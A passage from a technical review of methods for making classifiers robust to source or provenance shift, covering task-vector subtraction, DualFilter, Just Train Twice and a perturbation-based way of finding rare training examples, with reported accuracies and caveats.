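Task arithmetic changes a trained network's parameters directly. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) defines a task vector as the difference between the parameters of a fine-tuned model and those of the pretrained model it started from. Adding or subtracting such a vector can strengthen or remove a behaviour without further training. To reduce reliance on the source, a developer could fine-tune one copy of a network to predict the label and another to identify the hospital, then calculate

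θ_new = θ_label − λ × (θ_hospital − θ_pretrained),

where θ stands for a model's parameters and λ sets how much to subtract.

Ding's dissertation develops two methods based on task arithmetic, TAPER and DAPPER, and tests them on three text datasets, including one of distorted thinking patterns. Ding concludes that the dissertation's adjustment methods can make models more robust and can also raise their scores when the shift is extreme. Ding, Sheng and colleagues published a journal article on the approach in 2025, and Tan and colleagues plan to add such methods to their toolkit. λ is a hyperparameter, so choosing it by its score on the shifted test set would again be oracle selection.

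Tan and colleagues tested a related method, DualFilter. It trains one network to predict the label and another to predict the source, compares which parameters changed most in each, and uses the comparison to set some of the label network's parameters to zero. It averaged 58% on the source datasets and 41% on the attribute datasets, only slightly above ERM. Some parameters may serve both tasks, and removing those would also damage the model's ability to process the text.

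### Finding the rare examples without source labels

All the methods above require source labels for at least some examples. Just Train Twice doesn't need them for training. It trains a model briefly, then retrains with more weight on the examples the model got wrong. But the length of the first stage matters, and developers usually choose it using group-labelled validation data. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, the method averaged 58% and 38%, about the same as ERM.

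Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes looking for the rare examples at the end of training instead. By then a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, so its errors can no longer be used to find the rare ones. But its predictions for the rare examples may be fragile if it has memorised them individually. Kumar therefore blurs each training image and flags it if the predicted label changes.

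On Waterbirds, this flagged about 70% of the images in each of the two rare cells, compared with 7.3% and 3.5% in the common ones. Because the common cells are much larger, only 169 of the 462 flagged images came from the rare cells. Kumar then retrained the network with equal weight on the flagged and unflagged images of each label. Accuracy in the worst cell rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Balancing with the true cells instead gave 85.8%.

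The result comes from one dataset and one random seed, and the gain depends on a weak baseline. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from plain ERM on the same benchmark by choosing settings and checkpoints with labelled validation data. Text would also need a disturbance other than blurring, and ambiguous clinical notes might be fragile whichever hospital they came from. Such a method is less necessary for provenance shift, because a developer who pools records from several hospitals normally knows which hospital supplied each one.
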